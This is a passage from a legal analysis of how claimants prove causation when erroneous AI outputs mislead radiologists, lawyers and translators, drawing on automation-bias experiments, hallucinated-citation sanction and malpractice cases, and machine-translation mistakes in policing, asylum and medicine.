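The third row describes a bleed so faint that most radiologists miss it with or without the tool, so the developer can show that causation is unlikely even under the assumptions most favorable to the patient. In the last row, every radiologist follows the tool, so it cannot have helped any of them catch the bleed, and the two limits are equal.

### Changing the comparison from "no AI" to "correct AI"

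Suppose that only 5 in 100 radiologists miss the bleed when the tool correctly flags it. If the comparison case is a correct output, P0 falls to 5%. For the same radiologist and scan, changing the comparison from no AI to a correct output raises the result from 33% to 89% (40/45) for the claim with a P1 of 45%, and from 60% to 90% for the claim with a P1 of 50%.

P0, the error rate in the comparison case, depends on the alleged breach. If the claim is that the hospital should not have used an AI tool, P0 is the error rate without AI. If the claim is that a defect made this output wrong, P0 is the error rate with a correct output. If the claim is that the radiologist failed to check the output, P0 is the error rate of careful radiologists using the same tool. Experiments rarely measure this last rate because they record what doctors do, not what careful doctors would have done.

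A negligence claim against the developer may fall in between, because even a carefully built tool misses some bleeds. Suppose such a tool would have flagged this patient's bleed 60% of the time. Radiologists would miss 5% of flagged bleeds and 45% of unflagged ones, so P0 would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 45% = 21%. The probability of causation would be (45 − 21)/45, or 53%, so the patient would only just succeed.

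### The "relative risk above 2" rule

Epidemiologists call P1/P0 the relative risk. The probability of causation equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), so it is above 50% whenever the relative risk is above 2. In the two main examples, the relative risks are 2.5 and 1.5.

Some American courts use this arithmetic as a rule of thumb in claims over drugs and toxic chemicals. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter for US judges, explains that these courts let a jury decide the individual case once group studies show that exposure more than doubles the risk. Some courts treat doubling as a minimum, while others accept a lower figure if the claimant has further evidence. The chapter has new co-authors in the 2025 edition of the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, but Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes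 of Disease* notes that much of it carries over from the previous edition.

Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative. If the groups are comparable, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of causation above 50%, but the probability can also exceed 50% when the relative risk is lower. The rule therefore makes more sense as one way for claimants to succeed than as a requirement for all of them.

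English courts do not require a claimant to show that the defendant's breach doubled the risk either. The Court of Appeal relied on a doubling of risk in *Novartis v Cookson* (2007), in which a dye worker with bladder cancer had also smoked. But in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd* (2011), a case about asbestos and the cancer mesothelioma, the UK Supreme Court held that no rule requires this.

The main objection to the rule is that a group rate doesn't establish what happened to one person. Green and colleagues point out that epidemiologists study whether an agent can cause a disease, and that whether it caused a particular claimant's disease is outside their science. A relative risk is also an average, and they cite an example in which a figure of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else.

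The same could be true of radiologists. Suppose 1,000 of them read a scan after getting wrong advice from software, and each would have had a 10% chance of missing the bleed unaided. The advice raises the miss rate to 50% for the 100 who trust software heavily and to 11% for the other 900. The advice therefore caused 49 of the 149 misses, so the average probability of causation is 33%. But the probability is 80% for a radiologist in the trusting group and only 9% for one of the others. A court that applied 33% to everybody would understate the probability for the first group and overstate it for the second.

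Green and colleagues also warn that the arithmetic fails when two causes interact. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but together they raise it 50- to 60-fold. Fatigue and wrong AI advice might also cause more errors together than their separate effects suggest. If so, a study of well-rested radiologists would not reliably predict errors on a night shift.

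The strongest reply to these objections is that courts have no more certain evidence available. In the lead judgment in *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips wrote that "the law of causation does not deal in certainties; it deals in probabilities". A court that refused all group evidence would still have to guess how often radiologists miss such bleeds, probably from an expert's memory.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Schembri v Marshall* (2020) suggests a sensible middle course. A family doctor did not send Mrs Marshall to hospital when she had chest pains, and she died the next morning from a blood clot in her lungs. Her husband could not identify exactly how the hospital would have saved her. As Jacob explains in *The use of statistical evidence in clinical negligence cases*, he could still succeed because the judge was entitled to conclude from the evidence as a whole that her chances of survival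 would have been very high. That evidence can include group rates, along with whatever the court knows about the individual.

### Clinical experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Researchers first described it in aviation, and most experiments on professionals who receive wrong AI advice now involve clinicians.

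In 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with planted errors chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice.

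Those figures imply error rates of 23.9% and 9.5%. But the first group received wrong advice in only three of its six cases. If its error rate on the other three was also 9.5%, its rate on the flawed three was about 38%, and the probability of causation for those cases is (38.3 − 9.5)/38.3, or 75%. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how the physicians would have done alone. The 75% is also an average over physicians who looked at the advice and those who didn't. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

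Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a design that comes closer to the legal question. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first recorded their own answer, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, and could change their answer. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. Overall, the system raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

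The published totals imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of those, the physician's first answer was already wrong, and none of the 44 ended up right. In the other 48, the physician started with the right answer but changed it to a wrong one 17 times. Of the 61 errors that followed wrong advice, 17 were therefore new, so the probability of causation is 17/61, or 28%. Because each physician answered twice, this estimate does not depend on the assumption that wrong advice never helps, although the 44 uncorrected answers support that assumption.

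In the same study, the physicians' unaided error rate was 29% across all the questions but 48% on the questions CORA got wrong, which were evidently harder. An expert who carelessly used 29% as P0 would get a probability of causation of 56% instead of 28%, enough to change the verdict.

Using correct AI advice as the comparison has an even larger effect. When physicians started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. If they had done the same on the harder questions, correct advice would have avoided about 28 of the 44 initial errors, as well as the 17 new ones. The probability of causation would then be about 45/61, or 74%.

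Other recent experiments suggest that professionals resist a good deal of wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong judgement 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback reduced the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

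*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the lowest figures, from a large randomised trial. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and adopting the wrong prediction did harm, by the trial's strict definition, in only 12. A patient suing over one of those 12 readings would still have a strong case on causation.

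Earlier experiments had found large effects. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with a deliberately biased AI model. Visual explanations of the model's reasoning did not remove the effect, as *AI Consilium* (2026) also notes.

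The same year, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

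| Study | Errors after wrong advice | Errors in comparison case | Comparison case | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 66% | 48% | Same physicians before seeing AI | 28% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 38% | 27% | No AI | 30% |
| Trial in Pakistan | about 38% | 9.5% | Unaltered AI advice | about 75% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 80% | 20% | Correct AI advice | 75% |
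| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 55% | 18% | Correct AI advice | 68% |

(The last column applies the formula to each study's averages. All the values except the first are lower limits if wrong advice sometimes helps.)

The estimates are all well above 50% when the comparison is good AI advice, but both are around 30% when it is no AI. The studies differ in other ways, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole gap. Still, a patient suing a developer would clearly prefer a study that uses good advice as the comparison, and the developer would prefer one that uses no AI. Even the very experienced radiologists, who made far fewer errors after wrong advice, probably made those errors because of the advice.

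### Lawyers and translators

There is much less experimental evidence on lawyers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100 law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with Vincent AI, a research tool that looks up legal sources, or with no AI. Compared with students without AI, those using o1-preview handed in more invented material, and those using Vincent AI handed in about the same amount. The researchers did not plant errors, and students may not check citations the way practising lawyers do.

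Translation researchers have long studied "post-editing", in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. Green, Heer and Manning found in 2013 that post-editing was faster than translating from scratch and produced better translations on average. That average doesn't help a client whose contract contains a machine error the translator failed to correct. In a 2019 study of student translators, Masaru Yamada found that errors made by the newer neural systems are harder for students to correct because they resemble human errors.

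The shortage of trials matters less for errors that people seldom make unaided, and many AI errors in these professions are of this kind. Suppose a machine drops the word "not" from a contract clause, and 15 out of 100 translators who correct the draft fail to restore it. If only 1 in 100 translators working from scratch would have left the word out, the probability of causation is 14/15, or 93%, even though most translators caught the error. For an invented court judgment, P0 is close to zero and the probability of causation is close to 100%.

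Omissions are different because lawyers overlook cases even without an AI tool. A lawyer whose research tool fails to find the leading case is therefore in much the same position as a radiologist whose tool fails to flag a bleed. To estimate P0, someone would have to give the same research question to lawyers without the tool and count how many missed the case.

### Evidence about the individual professional

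The best evidence in an individual case is a reading that the radiologist recorded before seeing the AI output. If the radiologist first recorded "possible bleed", then saw the tool's "normal" result and reported "no bleed", the tool very probably changed the conclusion. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, who worked on the juror studies, says his group has found that a wrong AI result can make radiologists err where they were correct without it.

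If the first entry is already "no bleed", the tool made no difference compared with using no AI. It may still have made a difference compared with a correct output, which could have prompted a second look. A radiologist who knows that the tool will check the scan may read it less carefully at first, so this record is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the software.

The time spent on the scan is weaker evidence, but it can still shift the estimate. In the example where 45 radiologists miss the bleed after wrong advice, 15 miss it because of the advice and 30 would have missed it anyway. Suppose that 10 of the 15 spent under ten seconds on the images, and so did 10 of the 30. Then 10 of the 20 quick readers missed the bleed because of the advice, so the probability of causation for a quick reader is 50%, up from 33%. That is still not quite enough, though any further evidence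 of reliance would take it past half. However, nobody has measured how common quick readings are in each group, and the developer will say that a hasty radiologist would have missed the bleed anyway.

Details of the scan may matter more than details of the radiologist. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, showed that additional measurements can narrow Tian and Pearl's limits. In the following invented example, half the test scans show a faint bleed and half show an obvious one:

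| Scans | P1 | P0 | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 30% | 33% to 100% |
| Faint bleeds | 80% | 60% | 25% to 50% |
| Obvious bleeds | 10% | 0% | 100% |

If the patient's bleed was obvious, she proves that the tool caused the miss, but if it was faint, she can't succeed on the statistics, because even the upper limit on the probability of causation is only 50%. The combined figures show neither result. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to cases where an expert knows only some of the ways the relevant factors affect one another.

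The radiologist's own error rate can replace the group's. If hospital audits show that this radiologist misses 5% of such bleeds unaided, while colleagues miss 20%, the radiologist is less likely to have missed this one anyway. But the same radiologist is probably also better at resisting wrong advice, so an expert should not combine a personal P0 with the group's P1. There may also be too few records for a precise estimate. Two misses in 40 audited scans give a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%.

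Testimony needs the most caution. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An expert who knows where the bleed is may sincerely say that any radiologist would have seen it, which makes P0 look too low and the tool look more influential than it was. The radiologist's own account is subject to the same bias, and the radiologist also has an obvious interest in the result of the case.

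One remedy is to run a small experiment on the disputed scan. The parties could mix it with 50 others and give the set to radiologists who know nothing about the case. Half the radiologists would see the tool's original outputs and half would not. This would provide estimates of P1 and P0 for the disputed scan. But if 10 of 20 radiologists missed the bleed with the tool and 4 of 20 missed it without the tool, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from below zero to about 85%. Few claims are worth enough to justify paying for a panel large enough to narrow that interval much.

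### From the laboratory to practice

AI errors are much more common in most of these experiments than in ordinary work. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of Dratsch's later mammograms and in half the cases given to the affected physicians in Pakistan, compared with 2% of the readings in the lung pathology trial. This could bias the results in either direction. Participants who notice several mistakes may become suspicious, whereas a radiologist who has seen a tool get 200 scans right in a row may stop checking. But someone who has used a tool for a year may have learned where it fails.

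Experimenters can also plant errors in cases that people would get right, while real AI errors may cluster in cases that people find hard. Before seeing any advice, the physicians in Chanda's study did much worse than usual on the questions that CORA got wrong. If that pattern is general, experiments with planted errors overstate the probability of causation when the comparison is with working without AI.

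The settings are artificial too. Chanda et al. told their physicians not to consult books or colleagues, and some researchers choose difficult cases on purpose. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, describe their trial of a voice-based assistant as a high-difficulty stress test. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that its evidence on wrong advice comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, so applying it to ultrasound is extrapolation. An expert in the brain scan case would have to justify a similar extrapolation. The difficulty of checking the output may matter more than the type of image, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as checking gets harder.

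GPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout, the model CORA used in the physician study, are well behind today's best models. A better model's lower error rate does not directly reduce the probability of causation, which concerns only the cases in which the model erred. The remaining errors are likely to be harder for people to spot, which would raise both P1 and P0.

Citations may also make a wrong AI answer more persuasive. When physicians in Chanda's study started with the right answer and thought that a citation supported CORA's wrong one, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they gave it up in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Still, older experiments in which the AI offered no sources may understate how persuasive a wrong answer from a current system can be.

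If professionals always followed a tool, P1 would be 100% and the probability of causation would be 1 − P0. A claim that uses "no AI" as its comparison would then depend on whether the professional, working alone, would have been right more than half the time. That ability may decline with disuse. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so another change may explain the drop. But if reliance on AI erodes skill, P0 will rise, and a developer will find it easier to argue that the radiologist would have missed the bleed even without its tool.

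## Showing that flawed legal work or a flawed translation caused the loss

A court filing or a translation does no harm until somebody acts on it. A claimant who has traced an AI error into the finished document must still show that a judge, official, patient or other reader made a decision because of the error, and that the decision would otherwise have been better for her. A judge who looks up an invented precedent and finds nothing may rule the same way he would have if the brief had been perfect.

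### The case within a case

A client who sues a lawyer over a lost lawsuit generally has to prove that competent work would have produced a better result. American lawyers call this the case within a case, because the malpractice trial contains a second trial about the original dispute. The client has to prove the original claim and its value, or, if the client was the defendant, a defence that would have defeated or reduced the claim. Courts usually ask what a reasonable judge or jury should have decided, so neither side calls the original judge to testify.

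Suppose a builder sues a customer for $200,000 of unpaid work, and the customer argues that the claim was filed too late. The builder's lawyer files an AI-drafted brief that cites six invented cases, and the judge dismisses the claim as late. The lawyer was careless, but if no real precedent could have saved a late claim, the brief caused the builder no loss.

Now suppose that, under a genuine precedent, a customer's written acknowledgment of the debt restarts the deadline, and that this customer gave one. A competent lawyer would have cited the precedent, and the claim would have survived. The builder must still prove that the work was done and that the customer owed the money. In many states, it also matters whether the customer could have paid. If the customer had only $30,000, that may be all the builder can recover from the lawyer.

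An invented case seldom explains the loss by itself. The genuine argument that should have been in its place is usually what matters, and the client's expert needs to find one that was available on the day of filing. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) similarly warns that clients may be deprived of arguments based on authentic precedents.

Contracts and advice require a different reconstruction. If an AI-drafted contract leaves out a limit on the client's liability, the client must show that the other side would have accepted the limit, or that the client would have done better without the deal. California's Supreme Court required this kind of but-for proof in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003).

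In English courts, the client must prove what they would have done with proper advice, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019). The court can then value the lost chance of success, usually without retrying the whole original dispute.

### A new trial that real precedents would probably not have won

Joyce Barber sued an orthopaedic surgeon in Michigan over a hip replacement and lost after a five-day jury trial. Her lawyer asked for a new trial, citing two nonexistent criminal cases, and cited another invented case on appeal. The Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the denial of a new trial on 17 June 2026, in an opinion by Judge Matthew Ackerman.

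In *Barber v Morawa*, Ackerman (2026) explained that the request depended on what the jurors had supposedly told the lawyers after the verdict. One juror had allegedly asked his mother, who had had hip surgery, about the X-rays, and another had allegedly researched a screw online. None of this was in the trial record, so Michigan's rules required affidavits, but the ones from Barber's lawyers were not notarised.

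The court also found that Barber had not shown any effect on the verdict. Her lawyer argued that the law presumes harm when outsiders influence a juror. The real Supreme Court precedent he cited for this, *Remmer v. United States* (1954), concerns criminal trials.

Real authorities probably would not have won the motion. A careful lawyer might have found a civil precedent that presumes harm, but without valid affidavits the court would have had no facts to apply it to. The missing notarisation was a separate failing, and nothing in the opinion connects it to AI.

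If Barber sued her lawyer over both failings, the comparison would be with a lawyer who cited real law and had the affidavits notarised. That lawyer would still have faced sworn defence statements denying most of the story. The trial judge had also joined the conversation with the jurors and remembered it as the defence did. According to the defence, the one juror who disagreed with the verdict had described himself as "90% for the defense", and the verdict needed only five of the six votes.

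A new trial would then have given Barber only a second chance against a surgeon whom one jury had already cleared. If a competent motion had a 10% chance of success and a second trial a 30% chance (both figures are invented), competent work would have had a 3% chance (0.1 × 0.3) of winning her any money.

Michigan's Supreme Court set out a similar two-stage inquiry for lost appeals in *Charles Reinhart Co. v. Winiemko* (1994). The client must show that the appeal failed because of the lawyer's negligence, and that losing the appeal worsened the final result. The judge in the malpractice case, not the jury, decides whether the appeal should have succeeded, because that is a question of law.

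Barber could argue that the invented cases harmed her indirectly by making the judges distrust everything else her lawyer wrote. That is plausible, but it would be hard to prove because the court gave independent reasons for refusing.

### A default judgment and the defence that might have failed anyway

The link between false citations and a client's loss is much more direct when the court punishes the client for them. Flycatcher, a toy company, sued Affable Avenue LLC and other online sellers in a New York federal court. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that Flycatcher accused the sellers of offering its toys at unusually low prices. The claims included trademark infringement and fostering the sale of stolen goods.

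In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a motion to dismiss. A co-defendant's lawyer found that the brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and attributed invented quotations to eight real ones. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ordered Feldman to explain himself. His response quoted *Fahrenheit 451* at length and attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* a sentence from an article about that case. While waiting for the hearing, he filed another brief that cited another nonexistent case.

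On 5 February 2026, Judge Failla struck out Affable's motion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* and entered default judgment against the company, so Affable lost without a decision on whether it had done anything wrong. She relied on a Supreme Court precedent under which a client is bound by its lawyer's acts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) comments that the client's remedy is now presumably a malpractice suit against the lawyer.

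In such a suit, Affable would hardly need to argue about why it lost, since Failla explained why in her opinion. Feldman could still reply that Affable would have lost anyway. A default settles liability but not the amount of damages, which Failla won't decide until the claims against the remaining defendants are resolved. Suppose she awards Flycatcher $400,000. If Affable would probably have won with a competent lawyer, its loss is the full $400,000. If it would probably have lost even with one and paid $250,000, the default cost it $150,000.

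Top Experience Company, the co-defendant whose lawyer spotted the fake cases, filed its own motion to dismiss the same complaint on the same day. Failla decided it in a separate opinion, also on 5 February. Her reasoning there should be unusually good evidence of how a competent motion from Affable would have fared, at least where the two companies' positions were alike.

Failla also imposed the default for more than the original AI errors. She objected to Feldman's research methods, his refusal to check his filings and his unwillingness to admit what had happened, not to the use of AI itself, and she called the continuing pattern a significant reason for the default. This helps Affable against Feldman, but it would make a claim against the developer of an AI tool harder, because a lawyer who had withdrawn the brief when first warned would probably have avoided the default.

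Alabama's Supreme Court went nearly as far in *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026), a family's dispute over a trustee's duties. According to Fortune (2026), the court dismissed the appeal, called the lawyer's conduct egregious and barred the lawyer from filing there again without another lawyer's approval. Some of the judges thought the punishment too harsh. Because of the dismissal, a judge in any malpractice case would have to decide for the first time whether the appeal should have succeeded.

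### Sanctions compared with malpractice damages

Most reported penalties for AI-generated citations are sanctions, which courts impose to deter misconduct or to cover the costs it creates. A court can sanction a lawyer whose client lost nothing or even won the case.

| | Sanction | Malpractice damages |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | Usually the court or the opponent | The client |
| Proof of loss to the client | Not needed | Needed, usually through the case within a case |
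| The lawyer's state of mind | Honest carelessness is enough in Michigan; New York's federal courts require bad faith when the judge raises the issue | Carelessness is enough |

In *Barber*, the patient's lawyer must personally pay the surgeon's costs from the appeal. The patient gets nothing from the sanction. The surgeon's lawyers have to prove a narrower kind of causation, because Ackerman limited the award to losses that resulted directly from the appeal. The US Supreme Court imposed a similar limit in *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), which applies a but-for test to legal fees that a federal court awards under its inherent powers.

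The largest known sanctions also consist mainly of the opponent's fees. In an Oregon case over a family winery, the court imposed a $15,500 penalty and later added $94,704 in fees and costs. Other courts set an amount for each error. Ackerman notes that Oregon's Court of Appeals has charged lawyers $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a made-up quotation or a misstatement of the law. These amounts reflect the lawyers' conduct and the opponents' time, so they don't show what a client lost.

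Court sanctions and malpractice damages can differ widely, as one Ohio lawyer's record shows. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Arleesha Wilson received a $7,500 sanction for citing four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. The federal judge declined to hold her client in contempt, and the case went back to a state court. In a separate matter unrelated to AI, a couple won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute she had neglected.

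A sanctions order can still help a client who sues later. It describes what the lawyer did and may be strong evidence of carelessness. The client may also learn about the problem from the order. The court ordered Wilson to give her client a copy, and a federal appeals court made a similar order in *Park v. Kim* (2024).

A false citation sometimes harms the opposing party. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce dispute, a Georgia trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on nonexistent cases. The state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judge had acted on the invented cases, so reliance would be easy to prove. But the wife was not the lawyer's client, and courts rarely let a litigant sue the other side's lawyer for negligence.

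In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, in Illinois, alleging that the chatbot had helped a woman pursue two frivolous lawsuits against the insurer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* reports that Nippon is seeking $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages. No lawyer was involved in the filings, but Nippon still has a problem proving but-for causation, since a determined litigant might have filed the same lawsuits without ChatGPT.

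### Why decided malpractice claims are missing

No US or English court appears to have decided a client's malpractice claim over AI-made errors, although some claims may have been settled or decided in unreported rulings. That is striking given how often lawyers file false citations. Fortune reported that by May 2026 a database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,300 cases worldwide. Many of those cases involve people representing themselves, who have no lawyer to sue. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British tracker, and his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) counts both confirmed and suspected examples.

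Delay probably explains some of the gap. A client often can't measure the loss until the original case has ended, and Affable is still waiting to learn what it owes. In other cases, the judge or opponent caught the false citations before they harmed the client.

Which side the client and lawyer were on may matter too. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers or paralegals had submitted suspected or confirmed AI errors. The claimant's side was responsible in 64 (56%) and the defendant's side in 35 (31%). Most of these clients would therefore have to prove the original claim to win a malpractice suit.

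About 90% of the firms in the sample were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Most American states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so even a client with a good case may decide that a solo lawyer is not worth suing. At the time of her disciplinary hearing, Wilson had paid none of the judgments against her. English solicitors must carry insurance, which makes the decision easier for their clients.

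### Following a translation from source text to decision

A translator who uses AI usually starts from a machine draft, compares it with the source text and corrects it. For official purposes, the translator may then certify the translation by signing a statement that it is complete and accurate. US immigration authorities require such a certificate with every foreign-language document. The translator need not disclose in the certificate that a machine produced the draft.

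In this invented example, a man applying for asylum in the US submits a Turkish police report of his arrest. The report gives the date as 03.04.2023, which in Turkey means 3 April. He tells the asylum officer that police arrested him in April, but the certified translation gives the month as March.

| Step | What happened | Best evidence | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | The report says 03.04.2023 | The original document | The police wrote down the wrong date |
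| Machine draft | The software writes "March 4, 2023" | The edit history in the translation software | The translator typed the date |
| Human correction | The translator fixes two names and leaves the date | The same history, with times | Somebody else changed the date later |
| Certification | The translator signs | The certificate and the exact file it covers | The certificate belongs to another version |
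| Decision | The officer refuses asylum, citing conflicting dates | The written reasons | The officer had other sufficient reasons to refuse |

Professional translation software often records whether a sentence came from a machine and who approved it, so it can be easier to prove how an AI error got into a translation than how one got into a radiologist's report. It is usually harder to prove that the error changed the asylum decision. If the officer also doubted the man's identity and found that he could live safely elsewhere in Turkey, the decision might have been the same with the correct date. If an appeal judge notices the mistake and grants asylum, the man's loss is limited to the cost and consequences of the delay.

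Translators' standards make it fairly clear how a machine translation should be corrected. ISO 18587, an international standard published in 2017, covers full human correction of machine translations and requires the corrector to compare the output with the source. A translator who read only the English would have missed the error in the date, because "March 4" is correct English.

### Mistranslations in policing, asylum and medicine

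The best-documented police cases involve machine translations that no translator reviewed. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 and questioned him for several hours. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". Reportedly, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest.

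Causation looks strong there, because police would have had little reason to arrest a man for saying good morning. The bulldozer contributed too, since attackers had used bulldozers before, but without the false caption the photo only showed someone at work. If an Arabic speaker had read the original caption first, the arrest probably wouldn't have happened.

American courts have considered machine translation when deciding whether drivers agreed to police searches. In 2017 a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, whether he could search the car. The app translated this as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora said yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal judge excluded the evidence in 2018 because the consent was not clear enough.

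A Pennsylvania trooper had a similar conversation with Vismani Canales Carmenates in 2018, passing a phone back and forth. The app left some of his long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them. In 2021, an appeals court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence.

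Translation errors would be harder to prove in a damages claim than these rulings suggest. The prosecution had to show that each driver had validly consented, so doubt about what he understood helped the driver. A claimant suing a translator has the burden of proof, so the same doubt would help the translator. The cases also provide no evidence of how often a professional corrector would have let the errors through.

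In asylum cases, a flawed translation often does harm by creating a small inconsistency. Rest of World, a news site, reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking refugee who had told US interviewers that she was alone during an event. Her written statement used "we", and a judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. A translator who later reviewed the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The judge's stated reason connects the error to the refusal, but a damages claim would also require proof that the rest of her case was strong enough to succeed.

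Evidence from medicine consists mostly of accuracy tests. In 2019 Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. They did not follow patients, so the figures do not show how many people would have acted on the mistakes.

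Some translation errors are too strange for a patient to follow. When Taira and colleagues tested machine translation into seven languages in 2021, an instruction about taking ibuprofen became, in Armenian, advice to take an anti-tank missile for pain. A plausible error is more dangerous because the patient may act on it. Suppose a discharge sheet says "hold your blood thinner until Friday", meaning stop taking it, and the machine translates this into Spanish as "keep taking your blood thinner until Friday". The patient takes it and bleeds. She would have to prove that she read the sheet and followed it, perhaps by counting the tablets left in the bottle. If a nurse had told her in Spanish to stop, the hospital could argue that the sheet was not the reason she continued.

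A single mistranslated word can cause serious harm, as an older case without AI shows. In 1980, the family of an unconscious 18-year-old, Willie Ramirez, told staff at a Florida hospital that he was "intoxicado", meaning that something he had eaten or drunk had made him ill. Doctors took this to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose. He had a brain bleed, and the delay in treating it left him paralysed in all four limbs. The settlement was worth about $71 million over his lifetime. The mistake did so much harm because it determined which condition the doctors treated. A court would examine a machine's mistranslation of the same word in the same way.

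### Proof problems particular to translation

The injured person often can't read one of the two texts. The asylum applicant may not notice "March" in an English document, and the officer can't read the Turkish one. The error may therefore be discovered years later, after the translator has deleted the machine draft. But it is hard to blame the applicant for missing the mistake, because he couldn't check the English.

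Some claimants will try translating the text back into the original language with another tool. In the Kansas case, this turned the trooper's question into "Can I find the car?", which exposed the problem. But the second tool can also correct the first one's mistake by producing what the writer probably meant. A back-translation that matches the original therefore proves little, and the court will usually need a bilingual expert.

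Translations of speech are harder to check than translations of writing because the original may be lost. A police report still exists after someone translates it, but a conversation through a phone app may leave only the app's version, or nothing. If nobody recorded the speaker, an expert can point out odd phrasing in the translation but cannot give the correct translation. A claimant may then have to rely on witnesses who understood one side of the conversation.

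Experts also disagree because most sentences have several acceptable translations. In a German contract, "grundsätzlich" usually means "as a general rule", which allows exceptions, but in ordinary speech it can mean "absolutely". Suppose a clause makes a supplier "grundsätzlich" liable for delays. "Liable in principle" and "generally liable" would both be acceptable translations, but the English version says "always liable". An English buyer signs, then loses $50,000 when an exception applies.

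The buyer has to prove breach by showing that no careful translator would have written "always", and causation by showing that an acceptable translation would have changed the deal. If the buyer would have read "in principle liable" as a firm promise and signed anyway, the mistranslation caused no loss. But if "generally" would have prompted the buyer to ask about exceptions and negotiate them away, the claim is much stronger. The dispute can therefore require evidence about how the buyer read contracts and what the supplier would have conceded.

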